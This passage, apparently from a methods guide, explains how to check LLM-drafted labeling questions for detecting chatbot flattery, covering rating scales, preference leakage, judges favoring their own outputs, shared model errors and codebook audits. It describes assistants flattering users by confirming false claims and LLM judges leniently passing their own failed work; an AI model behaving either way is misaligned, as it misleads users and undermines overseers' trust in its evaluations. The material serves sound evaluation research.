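The "unclear" option mostly replaced wrong answers that were little more than guesses, as it should. But it also replaced more correct "no" answers than correct "yes" answers, which can raise the share of positives if the company discards the unclear items. Suppose a model would correctly label 100 replies "yes" and 900 "no" without the option. At Qwen's rates, 91 "yes" and 362 "no" labels would remain, and the share of positives would rise from 10% to 20%. At GPT-4o's rates, the share would barely change.

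These were factual questions, where "unclear" means that the model lacks the knowledge to answer. With flattery, the model's input usually includes the whole reply, and "unclear" is more likely to mean that the definition doesn't settle the case.

Song and colleagues also found that listing the answers as "(A) Yes (B) No" reduced the lean in most cases for three of the four models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning usually increased the lean, contrary to Huang's results for newer models trained to reason.

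Huang's own remedy goes further by removing the fixed answers. The model states its decision in free text, and a second model records which side it took. Two judging models agreed on 99.3% of these records, and 97.5% of the responses took a clear side. This adds a second model call for every item, but it is a good choice when the question has clear alternatives. It is less suited to flattery, where the difficulty is often deciding how much praise is too much.

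### A scale with a threshold

If the answering model rates each reply on a scale, such as 0 to 10, the company can choose the threshold for flattery by comparing the ratings with reference labels. In the invented example, the same ratings might give the lenient labels with a threshold of 6 and the strict ones with a threshold of 8. A yes/no answer already depends on the model's own threshold, so the company can't see which labels a different threshold would give.

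A model's score for a text depends partly on the design of the scale. Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, had five current models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. They changed one feature at a time: the number of points, whether decimals were allowed, or whether the scale included negative numbers. They then converted every score to a range from 0 to 1 and divided that range into equal thirds. A single change moved scores by about 0.1 on average and put about 20% of texts in a different third (29% to 40% for toxicity). Including detailed scoring criteria in the prompt made almost no difference.

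Negative numbers caused the most trouble for toxicity, which runs from none to a lot and has no opposite. The models seemed to use 0 for "not toxic" even on scales that started below 0. When scores from a −5 to 5 scale are converted to a range of 0 to 1, a harmless text scored 0 lands in the middle third, and a mildly toxic text scored 2 becomes 0.7, in the top third. On a scale from 0 to 10, a score of 2 becomes 0.2. Flattery also runs from none to a lot, so its scale should start at 0. A chatbot may not draft it that way, since models differ in which categories they treat as scales.

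The 20% figure comes from cutting every scale at the same relative points. Setting a new threshold for each scale would probably undo part of the shift, but it couldn't help where two scales rank the texts differently. A threshold is therefore valid only for the scale, question and model the company used to set it. Showing several items at once or asking for confidence can also change the labels, so those settings should stay fixed too.

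There is no agreed best length for a scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that agreement between model and human ratings was highest on a scale from 0 to 5 and lowest on one from 0 to 10. In tests by Wang and colleagues, accuracy was 25 points higher on tasks with three categories, and 44 points higher on tasks with two, than on tasks with five, and the labels were more stable. These results don't justify going back to yes/no questions, because with fewer categories near misses disappear and guessing succeeds more often, 50% of the time with two categories and 20% with five.

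The main drawback of a threshold is that setting it requires reference labels. If one item in ten is a true case, 200 randomly chosen items contain about 20. A threshold with 90% recall would find 18 of them and one with 70% would find 14, so the difference between the lenient format and the strict one would be only four items. The company can get more true cases by having its experts label extra replies with middling or high ratings, as long as it corrects for the uneven sampling when it estimates precision and recall.

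## Whether a reviewer, human or model, catches the errors

Before training a classifier, the company will probably have a person or another language model review the drafted questions or a sample of the labels. Either reviewer might notice a confusing question or an obviously wrong label. The missing question about false agreement is harder to catch, because nothing in the draft shows that it's missing.

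Few studies directly test the review of drafted questions. Most of the related evidence comes from studies in which models grade replies or people check suggested labels, so applying it to reviewers of questions is an inference.

### Asking the same model again

The easiest check is to ask the drafting model, in a new conversation, whether its questions are complete. Its approval is weak evidence that they are, because whatever led it to leave out false agreement will probably lead it to overlook the gap again. Chen and colleagues warn in their survey that model-written rubrics are consistent within one model but vary a great deal between models. The interview codebooks also agreed more between runs of one model than between models.

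Telling the model to play a critical expert doesn't make it an independent reviewer either. In the tutoring study, He and colleagues had four models label 825 remarks with no persona and with a persona based on each of the two education experts. Labels from the same model under different personas agreed with a kappa of about 0.68 to 0.90, compared with 0.48 to 0.64 for different models with the same persona.

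A different model is a better reviewer than the one that drafted the questions, but the two may still be related. Companies often train one model on another's output, and models from the same company share much of their training data.

### Preference leakage

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, measured how much a model favors the work of other models that learned from it.

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts.
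2. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model, the student, on each set of answers.
3. Pairs of students answered benchmark questions, and the original models judged which student did better.

The preference leakage score measures how much a student's win rate depends on which judge evaluates it. If the judges were neutral and equally good, the win rate would be the same with either one. Let W₁ be the win rate that judge 1 gives its own student, and A₁ the average of the win rates that the two judges give that student. W₂ and A₂ are the same quantities for judge 2 and its student.

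score = ½ × [(W₁ − A₁) / A₁ + (W₂ − A₂) / A₂]

Suppose each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge's student 40%. Both averages are 50%, so the score is 10/50, or 20%. If the judges agree on the win rates, the score is 0.

| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writing model had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
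| Same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| Same family but a different series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.8% |

If the two judges are equally biased, each gives its own student about 62% of the wins at a score of 23.6%, and about 51% at a score of 2.8%.

All the figures in the table come from one pair of models, GPT-4o and Gemini, with one kind of student. Across three pairs and two kinds of student, the score for the same model averaged about 15%, and it was close to zero for the GPT-4o and Llama pair. The judges in the last row were also older and weaker, which may explain part of the drop, because a judge that chose at random would score about 0 regardless of its relationships.

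The judges favored their own students without reliably recognizing them. When asked whether an answer came from their student, they were right 41% to 53% of the time, about what guessing would give. But a small classifier trained to identify which of the three students wrote an answer was right 82.4% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the score for one pair from 17.5% to 9.0%, so the judges were apparently responding partly to style. The bias was weakest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger on writing, which is closer to the task of judging flattery.

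This experiment tested grades for replies, so it gives no direct evidence about the review of questions. In a variation closer to labeling, the original models only chose the better of two answers, and the students learned from those choices instead of from text. The score fell to 5.2%, which is encouraging for a company whose classifier trains on labels. But even though yes/no labels can't carry a writing style, they can still pass on a definition of flattery that omits false agreement, which the score wasn't designed to measure.

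### Self-preference with fixed criteria

Clear yes/no criteria might be expected to remove this kind of bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested this with twelve models that judged their own and one another's work. They began with criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains no commas. For each judge, they counted only the criteria that the work had failed:

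ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On instruction following, 11 of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were statistically significant. The results were stronger for code, where judges assessed whether a program would pass particular tests. Most judges clearly favored their own code. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to judge it a pass if the program was its own as if it came from an unrelated model. The bias is less serious than that ratio suggests, because GPT-5 judged 97% of the code criteria correctly and the ratio compares two small error rates.

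The researchers also used the physicians' criteria for health conversations. No program can check these criteria, so they compared each judge with the majority vote of five models. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, they found that GPT-5 favored itself by about 4 points out of 100, and the small model Gemma 3 4B by nearly 11. Several other models showed no self-preference on this task.

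The result is directly relevant to who should answer the company's questions. If the same model serves as the chat assistant and answers the questions, it is judging its own replies and may be too lenient about its own flattery. The result is again only indirect evidence about the review of drafted questions, because people or programs had supplied all the criteria.

A majority vote of five models from different families reduced self-preference on the instruction-following task but didn't eliminate it. Dropping the criteria the judges disagreed on most also reduced it.

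### Different kinds of model, the same errors

A panel of models helps only if its members make different mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, looked for such differences between decision models and language models. A decision model takes a question with a fixed set of answers and returns a probability for each answer, without writing any text. Language models usually reason before they answer, so one might expect the two kinds of model to make mistakes on different items.

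The researchers compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. All five judged the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, which humans had also judged. From each of the seven sets that used rating scales, the researchers took Jev's 12 most confident errors, 84 in total. The three language models gave 252 verdicts on these items, and 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, about 50.3% would have done so, judging by how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on comparable items. For the Decider's confident errors, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated 94.8% of Jev's confident errors.

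A simple calculation shows what this does to the value of a second opinion. Suppose the answering model gets 10% of the labels wrong, and a second model agrees with 95% of its correct labels and repeats a share r of its errors. Among the labels on which they agree, the share of wrong ones is

0.10r / (0.10r + 0.90 × 0.95)

If r is 0.5, 5.5% of the agreed labels are wrong, so keeping only those labels cuts the error rate almost in half. If r is 0.96, 10.1% are wrong, and the second model hasn't helped the company find errors.

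The 96% applies only to Jev's most confident errors. Across all its errors, the language models repeated its answer 9 to 34 percentage points more often than expected, depending on the set. Some of the errors are also debatable. Of the 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed.

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the cause may be a difference in instructions. The human raters had each benchmark's original instructions, while the models received rewritten criteria that may have left out some of the raters' conventions. Jev and the language models mostly gave lower ratings than the people did, which could happen if they all filled the same gaps in the same way. The explanation is exploratory, and it fits the Decider less well. If it is right, a rule missing from a labeling question could lead several unrelated models to the same wrong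 label.

In this study, panels of judges were not clearly better than the best single judge. This is compatible with the benefit Pombal and colleagues found from panels. A vote can cancel a bias that differs from model to model, such as a model's preference for its own work, but it can't cancel an error that most of the voters share.

### Models that revise definitions

The tutoring study is closer to a review of questions, because it tested whether models can improve written definitions. In a preliminary experiment, He and colleagues had three automatic procedures revise the experts' first codebook without any expert labels. Two of the procedures treated labels as correct when several models agreed on them. On 586 remarks, accuracy fell from 55.0% with the original codebook to between 48.7% and 51.5% with the revised ones.

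Debate between models didn't settle the hard cases either. For 336 remarks on which the two experts had initially disagreed, He and colleagues gave each of two copies of GPT-4o one expert's label and had them argue for up to ten rounds. The copies reached the experts' eventual decision in 52.1% of cases, and in 47.6% when they also had personas based on the experts' dissertations. GPT-4o is an old model and a current one might do better, but it would still have to guess what the experts wanted. In their codebook audit, Tai and Li leave such judgments to researchers.

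Using a model to look for ways around the questions is more promising. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a procedure in which a model writes replies to satisfy a set of criteria, and any faults the criteria missed are turned into new criteria. The company could do the reverse and ask a model for replies that flatter the user but still get a "no" to the question about excessive praise. A reply that warmly confirms that 18 − 12 is 5 would be a useful example. However, the model will only find such replies if it counts false agreement as flattery, and judging by the first draft, it may not.

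### People who see the model's labels

Human reviewers can know what the company wants, but seeing the model's work first can influence them. A person who only labels by the same questions doesn't test them. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, capable models agree with people about as well as people agree with each other when all use the same codebook, and they would all miss whatever it omits.

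*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments on human reviewers, with 410 people and more than 7,000 annotations. Participants read quotes from community conversations, mostly about vaccination during the pandemic, and selected the themes that applied. A control group saw only the quotes. Other groups also saw labels suggested by a model, shown as a line of text, as text that named AI as the source, or already highlighted. Five people labeled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it.

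| | No suggestions | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66 to 79 seconds |
| Share of GPT-4's labels that the majority also chose | 40% | 81% to 87% |
| GPT-4's average F1, scored against the people's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The suggestions didn't make people faster, but the groups that saw them also had to rate how helpful they were, which may account for the extra time. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, so its F1 rose only because the human labels changed. For one theme, health education and support, F1 rose from 0.20 to 0.76. Suggestions from Llama 3.1 had a similar effect, raising that model's average F1 from 0.44 to 0.79.

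The suggestions would also have changed a substantive finding. Without them, the majority found four quotes in which people based their decision on data, making this the rarest of the personal motives for vaccination. With GPT-4's suggestions, the majority found 19, making it tied for the second most common.

Some of the assisted labels may have been better. Agreement without suggestions was low to moderate, there were no expert labels to compare with, and a suggestion may remind people of a theme they had overlooked. But these labels can't be used to measure how good the model is, because the model helped produce them. They also make reliability look higher, since everyone who labels a quote sees the same suggestion.

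Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Participants who saw suggestions failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the control group, so they hadn't stopped paying attention. They also reported understanding the task better. The participants were crowdworkers, and experts might resist the suggestions more. The study tested suggested labels, so it doesn't show that people would accept drafted questions as readily.

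A person who hasn't seen the model's output provides a cleaner check. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), one annotator had seen the model's labels and noted that this made them more alert to the category "Obedient". A second annotator, who worked independently of those labels, agreed with the first at a kappa of 0.49. That agreement isn't high, but the model can't have produced it by influencing both annotators.

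### People who see the model's categories

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) tested a task closer to reviewing a drafted set of questions. Four policy experts compiled lists of topics from interviews about AI policy in India. Two received a list of 22 topics drafted by GPT-4, and the other two worked without it. All four then agreed on a final list of 20 topics.

The experts with the draft mostly merged or deleted its topics and added few of their own. Together they arrived at 12 topics, while the pair without the draft arrived at 27. Five topics on the final list had no counterpart in GPT-4's draft: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia. Choi and colleagues credit these to the pair who hadn't seen the draft. Most of the five came up rarely, but civil society advocacy had 16.4% coverage in the first set of interviews.

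A company that sends a draft around for comments should worry that reviewers may improve every item on a list without asking what the list lacks. The evidence for this is thin, however, because each group had only two people. Each person also worked from an assigned interview, so the interview material may explain part of the difference between the groups.

In a second stage, the experts assigned the 20 final topics to paragraphs of new interviews, with and without GPT-4's suggested labels. This time the suggestions saved time, and the experts worked through 225 words a minute with them and 96 without. The experts' labels also moved closer to the model's, as the crowdworkers' had. GPT-4's precision was 44% when measured against the experts' unassisted labels and 71% against their assisted ones.

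People may also approve of a model's categories because they are well written. In the blind comparison in *Large Language Models in Thematic Analysis*, evaluators usually preferred the model's codes to human ones. All four evaluators agreed only five times, each time choosing the model's code. But the comparison tested wording more than coverage.

### Criteria that change during grading

Reviewers may also approve a question sincerely and change their minds once they apply it. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues observed this in a study of nine developers who used EvalGen, a tool for checking language model output (*Who Validates the Validators?*, 2024). The model under test had to pick out well-known names from tweets and describe each in a sentence. GPT-4 drafted the criteria, the developers edited them and graded outputs as good or bad, and the tool chose automatic checks that matched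 their grades.

Eight of the nine developers were pleasantly surprised by how well the drafted criteria reflected what they wanted. As they graded outputs, several wanted to add criteria for kinds of bad output they hadn't expected, though the tool made them finish the round and start a new one first. They also reinterpreted criteria they had already accepted. Two developers at first rejected any output that included something other than a proper noun, but later accepted outputs in which most items were proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria partly by grading. One developer who had started with the criteria regretted it: "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first."

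Two people can also approve the same words and mean different things by them. All the developers had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list Nike without the symbol. Both received the same automatic check, which looked only for the symbol and so matched only the second developer's grades.

Grading would probably have exposed the gap in the flattery question. In the earlier example, 20% of replies were flattering and the question found 12%, so about 8% of replies agreed with a false claim without excessive praise. The chance that 20 randomly chosen replies include at least one of these is 1 − 0.92²⁰, or 81%. A reviewer who noticed that the claim was false would have to decide whether the reply counts as flattery. If only 1% of replies were of this kind, the chance that the 20 include one would be 18%.

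Criteria drift isn't always an improvement. Accepting "most" instead of "all" may have been a better rule, or the developers may have got used to what the model produced. Someone who grades hundreds of replies from a flattering assistant could come to see mild flattery as normal. The study was small and short, with at most 40 minutes per developer and mostly one task. In *iRULER* (2026), people who wrote rubrics and then used them to revise essays also went back and forth between rubric and essay. One noticed that the organization criterion was also measuring grammar, and narrowed it. Another found it overwhelming to judge the rubric and the essay at the same time.

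Shankar and colleagues also compared checks based on human-chosen criteria with checks from a fully automatic system. For product descriptions, four checks based on the human-chosen criteria caught 73% of the bad outputs, while nine automatic ones caught 49%, with the same rate of false alarms. For summaries of medical conversations, each set of checks caught 33%. This is direct evidence that people can improve a set of criteria, although those people were the researchers, two of whom had already graded every output.

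### Three ways to use an expert's time

He and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of ways to involve experts. As reported earlier, the resulting codebooks differed widely in accuracy, and how the exercises worked may explain why.

The researchers first looked for cases where the experts' help would matter most. They scored how much the six labeling models, each from a different company, disagreed on each remark:

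D = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n

Here p is the share of models that chose a category, the sum covers the chosen categories, and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all six models choose the same category and 1 if they choose six different ones. A three-three split gives 0.39, and a split of four, one and one gives 0.48, so D is higher when the models choose many categories than when they divide evenly between two.

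The experts then did three exercises, one to two weeks apart, in the order shown.

| Exercise | What the experts saw | What they did | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing drafts | The model's revised definitions beside the originals | Accepted, rejected or rewrote each change | 52.0% or 53.7% |
| Answering questions | The original definitions and the model's questions about unclear cases | Wrote out the rule they would apply | 55.2% to 60.5% |
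| Labeling with reasons | Disputed remarks in context, without the models' labels | Chose a category and explained why | 64.9% |

The first codebook scored 53.4%, and the one the experts had revised over six months scored 57.8%.

Having experts edit the drafts, which is what most people would mean by an expert check, barely helped. The experts reviewed 12 categories. When the other categories kept their original definitions, accuracy was 52.0%, lower than with no revision at all. When the other categories used the model's unchecked revisions, accuracy was 53.7%, 0.6 points higher than the 53.1% the model's revisions reached without any expert review.

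The differences were largest for the ten categories on which the models disagreed most. Average F1 on these was 0.295 with the first codebook and either 0.263 or 0.346 after editing. It was 0.526 with the best version based on the experts' answers and 0.568 with the version based on their labels and reasons.

The model had to guess where the experts would draw each boundary, so an expert editing its draft has to notice wrong guesses in definitions that look sensible. When the experts instead labeled with reasons, they made each decision without seeing any model's answer. Other evidence indicates that people adopt suggestions, so the model's draft may have influenced the experts who edited it, but the study didn't measure this.

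The comparison is somewhat unfair to editing. Editing took each expert 53 minutes, while each of the other exercises took nearly three hours. It also came first, so the experts had no practice from the others. The most accurate codebooks also included changes to 24 or 25 categories instead of 12. The number of categories can't be the whole explanation, because one version based on the experts' answers changed only 12 and still reached 58.0%.

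This study applies fairly directly to drafted questions because, unlike the studies of suggested labels, it tested the review of drafted definitions. The main difference is that its model revised a codebook that experts had written, while the company's draft comes entirely from a chatbot and may have larger gaps.

Disagreement between models also misses errors that they all make. It was a good guide to difficult remarks, since accuracy was lower where the models disagreed, but a D of 0 means only that they gave the same answer. Even for the ten categories with the least disagreement, the average F1 with the first codebook was just 0.660. If six models all answer "no" to the question about excessive praise for the reply about 18 − 12, its D is 0, and an expert who sees only disputed replies will never read it.

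## Checks to run before the labels are used

The company can run all of these checks with a few people and several hundred replies. The order matters because some checks are much less useful once people have seen a chatbot's draft, and the early checks, which take little effort, remove faults that would interfere with the later ones.

### Write the concept down first

Before anyone asks a chatbot for questions, the people who want the classifier should read about 20 real replies and write a page on what they mean by flattery. In *Codebook LLMs*, Halterman and Keith put this step first and write that it "cannot be bypassed or automated". Their format for a category is easy to adapt to flattery.

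| Part of the entry | Flattery |
|---|---|
| Name | Flattering |
| Definition | The reply tells users what they want to hear at the expense of an honest answer |
| Include | Confirming a claim that the labeler can check and find false, with or without praise |
| Exclude | Stock courtesies such as "Great question!", and high praise for work that merits it |
| Example that fits | A reply agreeing that 18 − 12 is 5 |
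| Example that doesn't fit | A glowing review of a brilliant essay |

Hard cases will take most of the time. For instance, an assistant may confirm a false claim because it doesn't know the claim is false. Vennemeyer and colleagues count a reply as flattery only when the model can give the right answer, but a labeler can't tell that from a single reply. The company has to either count these mistakes as flattery or test the assistant separately by asking the same question without the user's claim.

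This check shows that false agreement is missing if anyone involved has come across it, but it misses whatever nobody has seen or thought of. The page has to come before the draft because people who start from a model's list may mostly edit that list, as the policy experts did with GPT-4's topics.

### Read the draft against the page

The company can now ask for a draft and look for three faults in each question.

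The first fault is asking about two things at once. A question like "Does the reply praise the user excessively or agree with a false claim?" may produce the right label, but a "yes" doesn't show which of the two happened.

Another check is for leading wording. "Does the reply fail to challenge the user's mistake?" presupposes a mistake, so a labeler has no sensible answer when the user was right.

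Finally, labelers must be able to base every answer on what they can see. They can't judge whether a user deserved praise for an essay if the screen shows only the reply. When a user describes a quarrel with a partner, labelers get only one side and can rarely know who was wrong, so a question about false claims needs a "can't tell" option.

To find what the questions leave out, the company should go through its page line by line and find the question that covers each line. Reading the questions one at a time only reveals problems with the questions already there. No question in the original draft covers the "include" line in the table. This check is probably the easiest way to notice that false agreement is missing, but it requires the page.

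The company should then get drafts from two or three models made by different developers, list every distinction that appears in only some of them, and decide which distinctions to keep. This catches choices specific to one model, but not a gap that all the models share.

### Pilot the questions on real replies

Next, the answering model and two people who had no part in the earlier steps answer the questions for about 50 real replies. Outsiders are important because, like the answering model, they have only the page to work from, while the people who wrote it will fill its gaps from memory. That may be why agreement on the European Council codebook discussed by Tai and Li fell from 0.78 among trained coders to about 0.43 among outsiders.

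The company should look for questions that get the same answer for nearly every reply, and for replies that the two people disagree on. Asking some questions in both directions will expose answers that contradict each other. Experts can then label the disputed replies and give their reasons.

Some useful tests need no correct labels, and Halterman and Keith recommend running them before paying for hand labeling. One is to reverse the order of the categories and count how many answers change. When He and colleagues did this with their detailed codebook for political events, about a fifth of the answers changed, but accuracy only rose from 0.619 to 0.625. New errors and corrections almost canceled out, so accuracy alone would have suggested that the order made no difference.

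A pilot catches confusing wording, unreachable answers and unstable labels, but it will often miss rare kinds of reply. It is also unlikely to reveal a missing question, because everyone answers only the questions in the draft.

### Label a random sample by the concept

For the next check, people use the page to label a random sample of replies without seeing the drafted questions or the model's answers. If the company can do only one thorough check, it should be this one.

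The earlier example of 500 replies shows why. The answering model said "yes" to 75 of them. Under the drafted question, 55 of those answers were right and 20 were wrong, and the model missed five replies that should have been a "yes". But 100 replies were flattering under the concept itself, including 40 that agreed with a false claim without excessive praise. The table assumes that none of the 20 replies wrongly marked "yes" was flattering in some other way.

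| | Judged by the drafted question | Judged by the concept |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 60 | 100 |
| True cases found | 55 | 55 |
| Precision | 73% | 73% |
| Recall | 92% | 55% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 87% |

The model's answers are the same in both columns, but only the second column shows that the company would miss almost half of the flattery. Accuracy of 87% is less impressive than it may sound, because a program that never labeled anything "flattering" would reach 80%.

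How large should the sample be? If a kind of reply makes up a share p of all replies, the chance that n random replies include none of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose the questions miss a kind of flattery that makes up 2% of replies. A random sample of 100 replies would have about a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of including none of it. With 300 replies, the chance would be about 0.2%.

| Random replies | Expected number of missed cases | Chance of none | Chance of at least three |
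|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 13% | 32% |
| 150 | 3 | 5% | 58% |
| 300 | 6 | 0.2% | 94% |

The last column matters because people can easily dismiss one odd reply, but three similar ones look like a pattern. The calculation assumes the labelers recognize every case. If they notice only half, the chance of finding none in 300 replies rises from 0.2% to about 5%. The calculation also assumes the company picks replies independently, so the company would learn less from 300 replies taken from 30 long conversations.

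If 300 replies contain no missed case of a given kind, the company can be about 95% confident that such cases make up less than 1% of its 10,000 replies, which could still be nearly 100 cases.

This check can show that the draft lacks a question about false agreement, but it can't reveal a gap in the page itself. So the labelers should have a way to mark replies that seem flattering but that the page doesn't cover.

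### The codebook audit

The labeled sample shows how often the answering model is wrong, and Tai and Li's codebook audit helps find out why. The audit splits the labeled texts into a development set for diagnosis and a held-out set used only for testing.

1. Screen the categories. The researchers calculate precision, recall and F1 for each one. They flag the category with the lowest F1 if it is clearly below the next lowest, and the category with the largest gap between precision and recall if that gap is clearly not zero. "Clearly" means that a 95% confidence interval excludes zero.
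2. Locate the confusions. A table of reference labels against the model's labels shows which categories the model mixes up.
3. Attribute the errors. For each major confusion, a person reads five to ten texts and chooses among the four explanations given earlier: a model error, a faulty reference label, an unclear rule, or a case that needs a new decision.
4. Revise the codebook, one entry at a time, and only where the same faulty clause explains most of the texts reviewed.
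5. Test each version on the held-out texts, without using the results to choose further revisions.

In the flattery example, the first step would flag the "flattering" category because its precision is 73% and its recall only 55%. Of the 45 missed cases, 40 are false agreement, so a reviewer who read ten of the missed cases would find about nine of that kind. The reviewer would then compare the page with the question and see that the problem was in the question.

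Tai and Li tried the audit on two published codebooks with Llama 3.3 70B as the answering model. The first codebook sorts news reports about political violence in Pakistan into twelve categories. "Other" was the weakest, with an F1 of 0.404 on the 573 development texts. The model labeled only 42% of the true "other" cases correctly and mislabeled another 30% as assassinations.

Two entries were at fault. The entry for "other" gave few conditions except that the event fit nowhere else, and the entry for assassination covered any body found with bullet wounds. Tai and Li gave "other" two conditions of its own and limited the rule about bodies to victims who had evidently been singled out.

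With the second codebook, for summit statements, the model overused the "descriptive" category, and 29 of the 70 statements it put there belonged elsewhere. The codebook contradicted itself, since one clause treated statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as descriptive, while another allowed speakers to claim credit for future actions. Tai and Li added two sentences to specify that such a statement is descriptive only if it credits no specific actor.

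The table gives F1 on the held-out texts, 1,045 for the first codebook and 321 for the second.

| Codebook | Category | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence | Other | 0.429 | 0.535 |
| | Assassination | 0.746 | 0.779 |
| | Riot (entry not revised) | 0.725 | 0.771 |
| | Average of all twelve | 0.731 | 0.734 |
| Summit statements | Descriptive | 0.623 | 0.605 |
| | Sharing credit | 0.589 | 0.653 |
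| | Claiming credit | 0.709 | 0.748 |
| | Shifting blame | 0.682 | 0.711 |
| | Average of all four | 0.651 | 0.679 |

The gains for "other", riots and sharing credit are statistically clear, but the remaining changes could be due to chance. In the first codebook, the average rose by only 0.003 even though "other" gained more than 0.1, so someone looking only at the average would have concluded that the revision did nothing.

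The revised codebook may also have made the model worse at one category, which the average doesn't show. The model found 33% of government attacks on civilians with the original codebook and 26% with the revised one, a loss of about five of the 78 cases. Tai and Li had left that category's entry unchanged because the reference labels were inconsistent. Near-identical reports of security forces destroying militants' hideouts were sometimes labeled as attacks on civilians and sometimes as attacks on fighters. Leaving the entry unchanged was sensible, because rewriting the rule to match those labels might have raised F1 without improving the rule.

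A revision that helps one answering model may not help another. The changes to the first codebook also improved results for "other" and riots with a second model, Gemma 4 31B. But for the summit statements, Tai and Li tried a further revision based on Gemma's errors, which raised Gemma's F1 for sharing credit by 0.044 and lowered Llama's average by 0.035. The company should therefore test revisions on the model that will answer its questions.

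The diagnosis doesn't need many labels. When Tai and Li repeated the first two steps on random subsets with only 20 texts per category, they found the same main problems in at least 96% of 200 draws. Testing a revision can take more. They suggest using about 8/p held-out texts from the affected category, where p is the share of the category's texts that have the error. In the example, false agreement without praise makes up 40% of the flattering replies, so the test would need 20 flattering replies, which would take about 100 random replies to find. An error affecting 5% of flattering replies would require 160 flattering replies, or about 800 random ones. This rule of thumb covers only recall and assumes the revision introduces no new errors.

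The audit catches unclear and contradictory rules. Its main limitation is that it measures errors against the reference labels, some of which a reviewer may find wrong. If the company had people label the sample using the drafted question, false agreement would never show up as an error, so the audit would miss the gap. A higher F1 means only that the model reproduces the reference labels better. Tai and Li didn't test whether people apply the revised codebooks more consistently.

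### Replace the category names with codes

One test in the audit measures how much the model relies on category names. The researchers replace each name with a code such as L001, leave the definitions unchanged, and have the model label the texts again. If the scores hardly change, the definitions are enough for the model. If the scores drop a lot, the names were providing information that the definitions lacked.

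In the codebook on political violence, F1 for "other" on the development texts fell from 0.404 to 0.235 when a code replaced the category's name. It was 0.416 when the entries were revised and the code was kept, so the new definition without the name did about as well as the old one with it. For the summit statements, removing the names made little difference.

He et al. ran a similar test on four small models. With codes in place of the names, F1 was 0.519 with the detailed codebook and 0.566 with a shorter one, but only 0.152 when the prompt had labeled examples without full definitions. The models evidently relied heavily on the definitions, although the prompts still mentioned some of the original names, so the test didn't fully isolate the definitions' effect.

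For the flattery task, the company could call its two categories K and L, remove the word "flattery" from the prompt, and keep the definition. If the model then catches more of the false agreement, the everyday meaning of "flattery" was probably making it miss those cases, and a different name may work better. The test takes little effort and can begin without reference labels, by counting how many answers change. But it can't show which answers are right, and it won't find anything the definition omits.

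### Check where the errors fall

A high overall score can hide errors that affect some groups of texts much more than others. Suppose the company compares 1,000 conversations about relationships with 1,000 about programming, and 200 replies in each group are flattering. Of those 200, 100 in the relationship group and 20 in the programming group are false agreement without praise, which a question about excessive praise misses. If the question identifies all the other flattering replies and produces no false positives, the labels are 94% accurate. Yet they show flattery in 10% of relationship conversations and 18% of programming ones, when the true rate is 20% in both.

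In *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias* (2023), Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao found this problem in a study of 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had labeled 789 of the interviews, and the study used 19 of their categories. The researchers compared three language models with small classifiers trained on the sociologists' labels.

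ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) was right on 90.9% of the labels, but its F1 averaged only 0.414, since many categories were rare. It also applied most categories too often. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' labels, but about three times as common in ChatGPT's.

The researchers then tested whether each model's errors were related to the interviewee's characteristics, such as refugee status, sex, education and income. For the small classifiers, they found evidence of this in one of 19 categories, about what chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold. For the language models, they found strong evidence in many categories.

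Some conclusions changed as a result. The sociologists' labels showed that refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children significantly more often than hosts did. ChatGPT's labels showed no significant difference, and the estimated difference was in the opposite direction. ChatGPT's labels also showed that parents had low ambitions more often when the eldest child was a boy, which the sociologists' labels didn't support.

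The models in the 2023 preprint are obsolete and were given machine translations of the interviews, so current models may make far fewer errors of this kind. Ashwin and colleagues argued in the preprint that if a project needs expert labels to detect the bias anyway, it is "probably preferable" to train a small classifier on them. They changed this to "may be preferable" in the version since published in a sociology journal. The milder wording seems right, given how much language models have improved.

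To run this check, the company breaks down the errors in its random sample by topic, language, length of reply and version of the assistant. With 150 replies from each topic in the invented example, it would expect to find 15 misses among 30 flattering replies about relationships and three among 30 about programming. A difference that large would be hard to overlook, but detecting a smaller one requires a larger sample. The check also can't reveal a difference between groups that nobody thought to compare.

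### Try other models and prompts on the final conclusion

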